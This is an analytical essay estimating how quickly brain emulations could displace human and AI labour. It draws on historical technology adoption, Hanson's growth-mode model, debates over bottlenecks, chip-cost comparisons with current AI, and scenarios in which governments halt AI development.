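Two kinds of historical evidence suggest how fast emulations might take over most work. The first is how long machines took to replace workers or working animals in a single trade. In the three cases below, going from 10 to 90 per cent replacement took 23 to 37 years. The second is the rare occasions when the whole world economy began to grow much faster, from which Hanson infers that the next such change might take less than five years.

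### Looms, tractors and telephone exchanges

Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but power looms didn't become clearly cheaper than hand weaving until the early 1820s, and then only for plain cotton cloth. Britain had about 240,000 cotton hand weavers at the time. Their number was down a tenth by about 1833 and nine-tenths by about 1856.

Part of the delay was technical. Early power looms kept breaking fine yarn, and inventors did not solve this until the 1840s. The rest came from the fall in weavers' pay, which dropped by roughly two-thirds between 1806 and 1830. A similar fall in human wages would delay an emulation's break-even point by four years if running costs halved every 2.5 years.

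Tractors were cheaper than horses on large American grain farms by about 1920, but corn and cotton growers had to wait for models that could drive between rows of growing plants, such as International Harvester's Farmall of 1924. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at almost 27 million around 1918. It had fallen by a tenth by about 1923, but didn't fall by nine-tenths until about 1960.

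The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri found that farmers were not especially slow to react. For many farms, a tractor was not worth buying until the 1940s, because tractors took decades to improve and farm wages stayed low until then. In their model, every farmer switches as soon as switching pays, and tractors still spread as slowly as they did in reality.

The third case is the replacement of telephone operators, who connected calls by hand. An inventor devised mechanical switching in 1889. AT&T, which ran most American telephone services, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. Dial telephones grew from roughly a tenth of its system in the mid-1920s to nine-tenths in the mid-1950s. Witnesses at congressional hearings around 1940 had expected full mechanisation within a few years.

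AT&T was slow to replace its operators even though it had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had been testing automatic switches since the 1900s. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) finds that nearly everything else in the business depended on the operators, including prices, billing, equipment and customer relations. AT&T had to redesign much of this before a machine could do the operators' job.

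Even then, automatic switching was worth its cost only in large markets. An exchange with *n* telephones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 500,000 for a thousand telephones and five billion for a hundred thousand. Manual switching therefore became unmanageable in cities but still worked well in small towns. Dial service reached those towns only as the technology improved and the towns grew.

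| Replacement | First clearly cheaper | From 10% to 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Hand weavers by power looms, British cotton | Early 1820s, for plain cloth | About 1833 to 1856 (23 years) |
| Horses by tractors, American farms | About 1920, on large grain farms | About 1923 to 1960 (37 years) |
| Operators by automatic exchanges, AT&T | About 1919, in large cities | Mid-1920s to mid-1950s (30 years) |

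All three changeovers took longer than the slower of the two paths in Levy Yeyati's model of AI adoption, which lasts 14.6 years. But the changeover times combine two kinds of delay. Some users took years to switch after the machine became the cheaper option for them, while for others it did not become cheaper until decades after the first sales. The second kind of delay mattered a great deal in all three cases, and emulations would face it too because wages differ so much between occupations.

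The changeover harmed operators even though it was slow. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that women who had been operators in cities that switched to dial were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later. Young women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to have jobs as before, because clerical and service work had grown.

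Some technologies spread much faster. Feigenbaum and Gross point to hybrid seed corn, which farmers could plant without changing much else. Its share of Iowa's corn crop rose from about 10 to 90 per cent in roughly four years in the late 1930s. The whole country took nearly two decades, largely because seed companies had to breed suitable varieties for each region.

### AI in 2026

AI is the newest case, and firms are still early in adopting it. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which a quarter of American businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is over 60 per cent. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent said they used it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*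 found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

Adoption often follows an S-shaped logistic curve. On such a curve, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes exactly four times as long as going from 10 to 25. If businesses went from 10 to 25 per cent in two years, they would take eight years to go from 10 to 90, which would be fast by historical standards.

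However, these surveys count a firm as a user even if AI does very little of its work. AT&T could have reported using automatic switching in 1920, when operators still handled nearly every call. No survey of AI users shows how close AI is to dominance, because that depends on the share of hours worked.

### Fitting growth eras to two million years of output

Hanson's evidence covers a much longer period. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000), he tried to describe the growth of world output since two million BC with a few simple curves.

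Most of the data came from estimates of world output by the economic historian DeLong (1998). Nobody measured output for most of this period, so DeLong inferred it from population, assuming that people lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced the earliest figures with newer population estimates based on genetics, which gave a series of 54 points.

Each curve is an exponential "mode", in which output doubles at regular intervals. Hanson first added several modes together. If mode *i* starts at size *A* and doubles every *D* years, total output at time *t* is

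W(t) = A₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

A small mode that doubles quickly has almost no effect at first, then overtakes the others. Hanson chose the sizes and doubling times that brought the logarithm of total output closest to the data. Four modes fitted well, but one, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious historical meaning. It seemed to be needed only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a simple sum of the other three to fit.

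He therefore tried a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual. It combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When *a* is 1, this is the simple sum. A larger *a* gives a sharper switch, as one would expect if the new way of producing things replaces the old. If *a* is close to zero, the two ways complement each other and the transition is slow. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function. With this function, three modes fitted slightly better than four had before.

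| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, CES | *a* at its arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 0.094 |

The usual doubling times of about 900 years for farming and 15 for industry are close to those from the simple sum. Hanson preferred the CES version, in which industry's own doubling time is only 6.3 years. He explained that the economy had not grown that fast because it was still in the middle of the slow transition from farming. In this version, industry does not become the larger contributor until 2020.

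### From the eras to a changeover of a few years

Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. In the CES fit, the economy doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

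The length of the transition follows from the same formula. The new mode's weight, *y^a* / (*x^a* + *y^a*), determines how strongly it affects overall growth. If the new mode grows much faster than the old one, the time for this weight to rise from 10 to 90 per cent is approximately

6.3 × D / a,

where *D* is the new mode's doubling time. (The 6.3 here is the base-2 logarithm of 81, and it matches industry's doubling time only by coincidence.) For farming, this gives about 2,400 years, and for industry about 425. Both transitions were shorter than one doubling of the previous economy, which is the regularity Hanson relies on.

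The table applies the formula to the next transition, using three possible doubling times.

| New doubling time | If as sharp as farming | If as gradual as industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 years |
| 1 month | 2.6 months | 5.6 years |
| 1 year | About 3 years | About 70 years |

Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article describes the gradual version, in which the economy would begin to double annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal growth and might grow a millionfold within two more years. His 2016 forecast of a takeover within five years is probably based on this scenario.

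The measured period starts very early on this path. In the paper's example, the change becomes noticeable when growth is 6 per cent above its former rate, for instance when it rises from 4 to 4.24 per cent a year. The new mode's weight is then only about one in 5,000. The path also tracks output rather than hours worked, so it cannot date either the first break-even point or dominance.

The table also shows that no earlier transition was short when measured in years, so Hanson did not find independent evidence for a short changeover. He gets a changeover of a few years by assuming that the new economy would have a doubling time of weeks. If it doubled only once a year, a transition as gradual as the industrial one would take about a lifetime.

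### How stable is the forecast?

Hanson's forecasts of the next doubling time have varied a lot. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. The 2000 revision gave one to two weeks with the CES fit and about three weeks to four years with the simple sum. In the abstract of another version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days, and he puts the change within the next century. For *The Age of Em*, he chose one month.

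The IEEE article says that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold from a doubling time of about 15 years, and concludes that the economy would double in a week to a month. But speeding up a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives a range of about three weeks to three months. The published range makes more sense with the 6.3-year doubling time from the CES fit, which the article does not mention.

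The world economy has not yet grown as fast as the CES fit implies. With the paper's parameters, output should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019. The actual doubling time was 19 years, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). Part of the gap arises because DeLong's preferred series adds growth for new kinds of goods, but the same adjustment would shorten the 19 years only to about 16. This suggests that 15 years is a better starting point than 6.3. Starting from 15 years, the next doubling time would be a few weeks to a few months, even if the rest of the pattern holds.

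Hanson tested his method by fitting it only to data from before 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition about 40 years too late. Hanson concluded that the method was better at predicting growth rates than dates.

This is a good result for the simple sum, but industry had already arrived by 1900, so it does not show that the method can predict a new mode. A harder test would start in 1700, when someone applying the 246-fold speed-up from hunting to farming would have expected the next economy to double every 3.7 years. The industrial economy has taken about four times as long to double.

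### Two transitions and uncertain data

The method's main weakness is that it relies on only two transitions between economic modes. Hanson adds an earlier one by counting the growth of animal brains as a mode, with a doubling time of 34 million years, but admits that brain size is not directly comparable to output. The two economic transitions also differ greatly in sharpness, so the forecast ranges from six weeks to three years even with a fixed doubling time.

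The early data are poor. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical account of Roodman's research, quotes the researchers who made widely used population estimates as saying that they had not "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." DeLong called the fourfold increase for new goods since 1800 somewhat arbitrary. Hanson's series has only a couple of population estimates from before 10,000 BC.

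These errors have a limited effect on the comparison with farming. Hanson puts the population at about 10,000 two million years ago and 4 million when farming began, which implies that it doubled roughly every 230,000 years. If the starting population was really 100,000, it doubled about every 380,000 years. In either case, growth was hundreds of times faster under farming.

A more serious problem is that a very different curve also fits. Roodman uses a model in which the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy, because a larger economy produces more innovation. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation,

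growth rate = s × y^B,

where *y* is world output and *s* a constant. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from the 19 years that the last doubling took, the economy would need about 38 years and seven more doublings before it could double in less than a year. The same history therefore supports either a sudden jump or an acceleration spread over four decades.

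Models of smoothly accelerating growth have also made failed predictions. The simplest ones reach infinite output on a definite date. In 1960, three scientists calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. When Hanson fitted such a curve, it reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was more than five times that of his own model. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that data from the first five centuries AD would have put the date of infinite output between 1700 and 2000. Roodman's preferred estimate has a median date of 2047. Since infinite output is impossible, he takes this as a sign that the economy may be less stable than it looks.

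Other economists doubt that growth is exponential even within an era. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that, across countries and periods, total factor productivity (the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain) grows by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. This weakens the assumption that growth is normally exponential between jumps, but it doesn't rule out a jump caused by a vast increase in the number of workers.

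### Why would emulations start a new era?

The historical pattern does not identify the technology that would come next. Hanson wrote in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) that nobody knows exactly what made growth rates change. He suggested in his 2000 paper that each faster mode might become possible only when the economy reaches some minimum size. That could explain why growth sped up, but not why the speed-up should be a hundredfold or more, or why emulations should cause it.

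He settled on emulations partly by ruling out other sources of faster growth. Farming, energy, transport and construction are each too small a share of a rich economy for improvements to transform growth, whereas human labour affects everything. The IEEE Spectrum article gives three reasons why machine workers would speed up growth. First, factories could make them faster than people can raise and educate children, which he thought could double or quadruple the growth rate. Second, the cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so machine workers would keep getting cheaper. Third, wider use of computers would make computers improve even faster.

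Cutting the doubling time from 15 years to one month requires a 180-fold speed-up. If faster production of workers accounts for a factor of two to four, the other two effects must together account for a factor of 45 to 90. The article does not calculate those two effects.

*The Age of Em* makes a more direct argument, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes. In about one to three months, machine shops and factories can already make machines similar in quantity, variety and value to the ones they contain. If emulations supplied the labour, the whole economy might reproduce itself at about that rate. This mechanism is real and does not depend on the eras. But a machine shop buys its steel, motors and electronics from other firms, which would all have to expand equally fast, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

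*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects more generally to forecasting from past trends. Such trends can help correct a known bias, such as people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. But the essay expresses doubt that a trend can guide forecasts in the same way when nobody has a reason to expect it to continue. For emulations, the pattern shows at most that very large jumps in growth have happened before, so forecasting another is not absurd.

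### The argument over bottlenecks

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, called monthly doubling the "single craziest claim" in *The Age of Em*. In a review on Econlib, he argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, including zoning rules, regulation, natural resources and suitable locations. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. He said he would be amazed if an emulation economy even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In a shorter Econlib piece (2016), he predicted that the world economy will never double in a single year.

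Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He also thought a city or nation would have a strong motive to remove the obstacles if that might let it dominate the world.

Caplan replied on Econlib that monthly doubling would require overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because faster change runs into more of them. He put the chance of monthly doubling, even if emulations arrived, at one in a million or less, and predicted that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree. Hanson later wrote in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that Caplan seemed to accept what standard growth models predict when factories can make substitutes for workers, and rejected the result only because of bottlenecks.

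Hanson is right that earlier bottlenecks were not permanent, but people took centuries or millennia to overcome them, so his examples do little to show that the next set could be overcome in a few years. Yudkowsky, commenting on Caplan's shorter verdict, asked which bottleneck no amount of technological progress could double within a year. That is a fair challenge to the word "never", but it also does little to show what could happen in the first few years, when emulations would still depend on today's mines, ports and planning offices.

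Emulations could still take over quickly even if Caplan is right about growth. If every emulated hour replaced a human one, they could do so without any increase in output. If people instead kept all their jobs and emulations added an equal number of hours, output would rise by 62 per cent, assuming that labour receives 70 per cent of income and there is no extra capital. Spread over five years, that adds about 10 percentage points to annual growth, far less than Hanson expects. If the growth rate could only double from its recent level, as Caplan supposes, the same increase would take about 13 years.

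In his Slate Star Codex review, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that Hanson mocked the idea of a sudden explosion in machine intelligence while expecting most of civilisation to pass from humans to emulations in a year or two. He did not object to the speed itself. Hanson's general reason for treating the two differently is that he expects growth to come from a whole economy of firms trading with one another, whereas the explosion he mocks takes place inside one project. That distinction is reasonable as a point about who would gain power, but it does not make a changeover of a year or two any more likely.

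Peter McCluskey, reviewing Hanson's book, doubted that the emulation economy would last many subjective centuries before someone built an AI from scratch. Hanson answered a similar point in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, on Overcoming Bias, saying that ten doublings might take only ten months of calendar time but would contain at least ten subjective centuries. This requires emulations that run more than a thousand times as fast as people. The first emulations seem unlikely to run more than five times as fast as people, and at that speed ten months would contain about four subjective years.

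### Why emulations may fit neither record

The two kinds of evidence give timescales that differ by about a factor of ten. Replacing hand weavers, horses or operators took decades, and each change affected only one kind of work, but Hanson's gradual path would transform the entire economy in three to six years. In the past, broad changes took longer than narrow ones. The whole industrial transition took about 425 years in the CES fit of Hanson's own history, while the power loom replaced most hand weavers in 23.

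Some of the things that slowed earlier changeovers would matter less for emulations. Early tractors and power looms could do only part of the work, whereas a good emulation could do nearly any desk work that the person it was copied from could do. AT&T had to redesign its business around automatic switches, but an emulated operator with a suitable connection to the switchboard could have done the old job. Some towns were too small for an automatic exchange, but even a small firm could rent an emulation by the hour.

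Hybrid corn may be the closest precedent, since farmers could use it without reorganising their farms. Its spread was still delayed because seed companies needed a different variety for each region, and emulation companies would similarly need to scan or train a suitable worker for each occupation. Falling wages would also slow adoption, as they did for the power loom.

The growth eras are also a poor guide to the early years, because until emulations had built a new supply chain, their numbers could grow only as fast as today's chipmakers and power companies expanded.

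That rate gives an estimate that depends on neither record. If human hours stay constant, emulated hours must grow 81-fold for the emulated share of all work to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. If the stock of hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, and emulations use a constant share of it, the rise takes 4.8 years, and emulations do half of all work after 2.4. If electricity supply limits growth to sixfold in four years, the rise takes nearly ten years. Both times would be shorter if the number of chips each emulation needs kept falling, and longer if employers took as long to adapt as AT&T did.

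## What changes if other forms of AI have already taken the work?

In Hanson's scenario, cheap emulations arrive while people still do most of the thinking in the economy. He expected emulations to come first because, as he estimated in a 2016 post on Overcoming Bias, ordinary AI would need two to four centuries at past rates of progress to reach human ability in a typical subfield, while emulations might take about one century. Some people already expected human-level AI within a decade or two, but he remembered earlier AI demonstrations that had seemed just as impressive at the time.

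AI has since progressed much faster than that, while nobody has emulated a mouse brain. In late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

### Which will come first?

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a very small brain, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years with about $100 million. If that works, a mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. These figures are optimistic, and Schons says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The human figure also seems to depend on methods continuing to get cheaper, because scaling up Schons's estimate for a mouse wiring diagram gives about $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram alone.

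Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people with expertise in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields which kind of computer system would first have conscious experience. The median answers were 50 per cent for machine learning, 15 per cent for brain simulation, 10 per cent for other designs and 20 per cent for it never happening. They thought brain simulations more likely than machine learning to be capable of consciousness at all (88 per cent against 70 per cent), but expected machine learning to become conscious first because it receives far more funding and is advancing faster.

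In the same survey, 89 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely that any conscious computer would exist before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. One reason respondents gave was that emulation could come first only if governments agreed to halt work on other AI.

These answers are about consciousness rather than work. An AI that did every job without experiencing anything would not count, so the 15 per cent probably overstates the chance that emulations will be the first machines to do most human jobs. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think conscious computers are likely or important.

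Hanson and Matthew Barnett have bet more directly on which will come first. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance of winning.

### The same work on the same chips

Emulations could arrive after other forms of AI and still succeed if they were cheaper. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word document. A leading AI model produces about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words), which cost three to nine cents. An emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, making the document roughly a million times as expensive.

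That ratio is a poor guide to the value of the work. By the same method, a professional who spends three hours on the document at $200 an hour costs at least 6,000 times as much as the AI, but employers still pay people to write. Professionals spend much of their time finding out what the document should say. If the AI used a hundred times as many tokens to do that research, it would cost $3 to $9, and the emulation would still cost thousands of times more.

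In another comparison in the memo, the 20,000 H100s that one emulation needs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at 8 to 16 chips per copy, or 200 copies if future models need 100 chips each. This comparison is more useful, but it counts each copy of a model as one worker. That understates the AI's output, because one copy can serve many users at once. It also understates the emulation's output, because an emulation could think at up to five times human speed and might do better work.

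Suppose that one copy of the AI does as much work per hour as one person. Let *p* be the rent for a chip, *K* the number of chips an emulation needs, *s* its speed and *k* the number of chips the AI needs. The emulation is cheaper when

*p* × *K* / *s* < *p* × *k*.

Cheaper chips would help an emulation's owner undercut human workers, but not an AI running on the same chips, because the rent per chip would fall equally for both. An emulation that runs on 20,000 chips at five times human speed uses 4,000 chip-hours for each hour of thought, compared with 8 to 16 for the AI. It would have to become 250 to 500 times as efficient to match today's models, which are also getting cheaper to run. A computer built specially for emulation, with cheaper memory, could close part of the gap.

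The memo concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI for ordinary cognitive work, even after developers compress them into smaller networks. The brain evolved under tight physical limits, and much of its activity serves purposes other than abstract thought. A faithful copy would inherit these inefficiencies. The argument is sound, but the exact ratios are less certain. They depend on the figure of 20,000 chips, which comes from an appendix, and according to a note with the memo, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices.

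### Hanson's case for brain software

Hanson argued in 2019 that computers have been overtaking people partly because computer hardware improves quickly and brains hardly change. Emulation would end this advantage, since brain software could then run on the same chips. Whether an emulation or another program did a given task would then depend on the software. Because tasks and programs vary so much, he expected emulations to remain competitive at many tasks for a long time, and even to win back jobs that people had recently lost to computers.

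In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 5 per cent of future situations. By 2019 he gave it an 80 per cent chance of being a useful guide, and offered to bet on it at even odds. He thought it would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10 per cent of world income, which is probably far short of dominance.

*How Does Brain Code Differ?* gives Hanson's reasons for trusting brain software. Brains take up space and energy, so evolution could not add more brain for every new ability and had to keep finding more general and compact ways to organise what was already there. Over a very long time, this produced software that is tangled but well integrated and extremely general. Programmers have plenty of memory, so they usually write new, separate code for each job, and that code becomes harder to change as conditions change. Hanson concluded that ordinary programs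 would handle narrow details, while brains would keep broad tasks that depend on many others, such as management.

The AI of 2025 and 2026 does not fit this division. Developers don't write a large language model piece by piece. They train it by repeatedly adjusting a fixed quantity of numbers until the whole network performs better. This is a computationally demanding search with limited space, much like the process that Hanson thinks made brains so capable, and the result is also tangled and general. He did mention code derived from statistical analysis of large datasets, but only as a small part of the total. He may be right about why brains are good at broad tasks, but if so, AI could become good at them in the same way.

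Emulations would also have a hardware disadvantage, because the H100 circuits that AI models use are about 15 times as fast as those a brain model can use.

Hanson was also confident because he doubted that a single team would suddenly invent an AI that could do almost everything. So far he has been right, since several companies have advanced more or less together. But several competing AIs can take over a job as completely as one can, so emulations are left with no more work than if a single team had invented such an AI.

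His point about momentum has held up better. He expected brains to keep an advantage in tasks that need a lot of coordination with other tasks brains already do. That fits the slow spread of AI through businesses, but this advantage helps human workers more than emulations, which would also be newcomers.

### Would AI shorten the costly phase?

AI is already making brain maps cheaper. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the human labor needed to correct the wiring diagram of one mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, reduces this work about 80-fold, which would cut the cost to between $90 million and $260 million. The same saving on a human brain would still leave nearly four billion hours of corrections, or a year's work for about two million people.

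Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process. Emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, and chemical reactions limit the speed of many of them. Researchers also need practical skills that take years to build. New discoveries could add work, for instance if an accurate model needs hundreds of chemical labels for each neuron instead of a few.

By the memo's estimate, a much more capable AI would need about a year to produce a human emulation. That includes 3 to 12 months to find the rules by which synapses change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a person. Even a superintelligent AI would have to wait 1 to 3 months for each batch of laboratory neurons to mature.

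An emulation that arrived this early would be expensive at first, but the expensive phase might last months instead of a decade or more. Unlike Shulman's emulated engineers, AI researchers could start looking for ways to cut costs before the first emulation existed, and would need the finished emulation mainly for tests. Tests of memory and learning would still take time.

Chips would be plentiful, but AI companies would already be using them. The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If the world had 300 million H100-equivalents in 2030, as the slower growth forecast implies, they could hold 15,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each. But anyone running emulations would have to outbid AI companies for the chips. If AI could do a $200-an-hour job on 16 chips, a chip might rent for over $12 an hour, and an emulation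 would cost six times as much to run as it would at $2 per chip-hour.

### How much work would be left?

In many forecasts, people still do plenty of work that emulations could take. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61 per cent but expected most economic trends to continue. They did expect the share of American adults in the labour force to fall to 58 per cent, well below official projections for 2050.

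In an extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030, and pay for cognitive work is 11.5 per cent lower than it would be without AI. If the cost of running an emulation halved every 2.5 years, a wage cut of that size would delay its break-even point by only about five months. Employment also moves towards other occupations, and an emulation would need a robot body for many of those jobs.

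Forecasts that assume AGI has arrived leave less work for humans. A Metaculus question from 2024, *Five years after AGI*, asks what share of the American population will have jobs by then. The median forecast in July 2025 was about 37 per cent, based on only 23 forecasters. The actual ratio has recently been about 60 per cent.

The table shows what share of all work emulations would do if they took every remaining human job. It assumes that AI does all the work people have lost and hours per job stay the same. The last column also assumes that AI has added new work equal in amount to all the work people used to do.

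| Employment ratio five years after AGI | Emulations' share, no new work | Emulations' share, total work doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 52% (upper quartile) | 87% | 44% |
| 37% (median) | 62% | 31% |
| 24% (lower quartile) | 40% | 20% |

Emulations could therefore replace every human worker and still not do most of the world's work. They would have to take work from other AI, which would be much harder than undercutting people if that AI needs far fewer chips than emulations do.

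Emulations might not be able to undercut people either. If wages converge on the cost of computing, as in Restrepo's (2025) growth model, a person whose job AI can do on 16 chips will end up earning about the rent on 16 chips. An emulation that needs more than 16 chip-hours of computing for each hour of thought will never break even in that job, however cheap chips become. Work would then never shift to emulations, although AI might already have taken people's jobs.

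Some demand for particular people would remain. A client might want advice from one trusted person, or readers might want new books by a favourite author. According to the memo, any case for emulations has to depend on someone's identity, values or way of reflecting. People might also pay to be emulated because they hope to live longer, so emulations could become numerous without doing much of the world's work.

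### If governments halted other AI

The question of how fast emulations could take over most of the world's work still applies if governments halt the development of other AI before it can do most jobs, and maintain the halt. The memo's guess is that, in a world where emulations would be useful for safety, there is a 10 per cent chance that world politics would permit this.

The halt would have to last for decades. If it has a constant chance of collapsing each year and an average life of *L* years, the chance that it lasts *T* years is

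e^(−*T*/*L*).

Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is about 22 years away. If halts last ten years on average, a halt has an 11 per cent chance of lasting 22 years. The chance rises to 33 per cent if the average is 20 years, and to 64 per cent if it is 50. The emulations would then need more time to become cheap and numerous.

Governments could shorten the wait for emulations by letting AI develop further before they stopped it. An AI that could do the work of human researchers might produce an emulation in about a year. But it could also do many office jobs, and people would keep those jobs only if governments restricted the use of existing AI as well as banning the development of better AI.

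If a halt to AI development also banned running large models, it would free up perhaps 50 million chips, and the price of renting chips would fall sharply. Memory would probably get cheaper too. If DRAM fell from $1.90 to 25 cents per gigabit, the memory for one emulation would cost about $4 million instead of $30 million. But if chips wear out after four years, today's chips would be useless long before the late 2040s.

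Later chips might improve more slowly, because AI companies would no longer be paying for rapid growth. If manufacturers kept making 30 million H100-equivalents a year, about their output in 2026, Wright's law with the learning rate used earlier implies that the cost of computing would take eight years to halve and another 44 to halve again. The slowdown would probably be milder, since other buyers would still want better chips, but emulations could spend much longer in the costly phase. Once emulations became profitable, manufacturers would also have to rebuild an industry that is now growing very quickly. Data centre buildings and power lines last longer than chips, so some of today's investment would still help.

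Inspectors would probably enforce the halt by watching large data centres. A single early emulation would need 20,000 chips, so each project would have to show that it was not secretly training an AI. Governments might also ban emulation research because, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues, partial progress towards an emulation would help people build other AI.

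The memo gives reasons to doubt that this effect is large. It finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two of the major advances in deep learning: the original idea of neural networks and the convolutional networks that process images. It estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. But a halt would probably justify much larger budgets. The memo predicts that emulation would arrive meaningfully sooner if it received hundreds of billions of dollars, as AI does now. Spending on that scale could also contribute more to AI.
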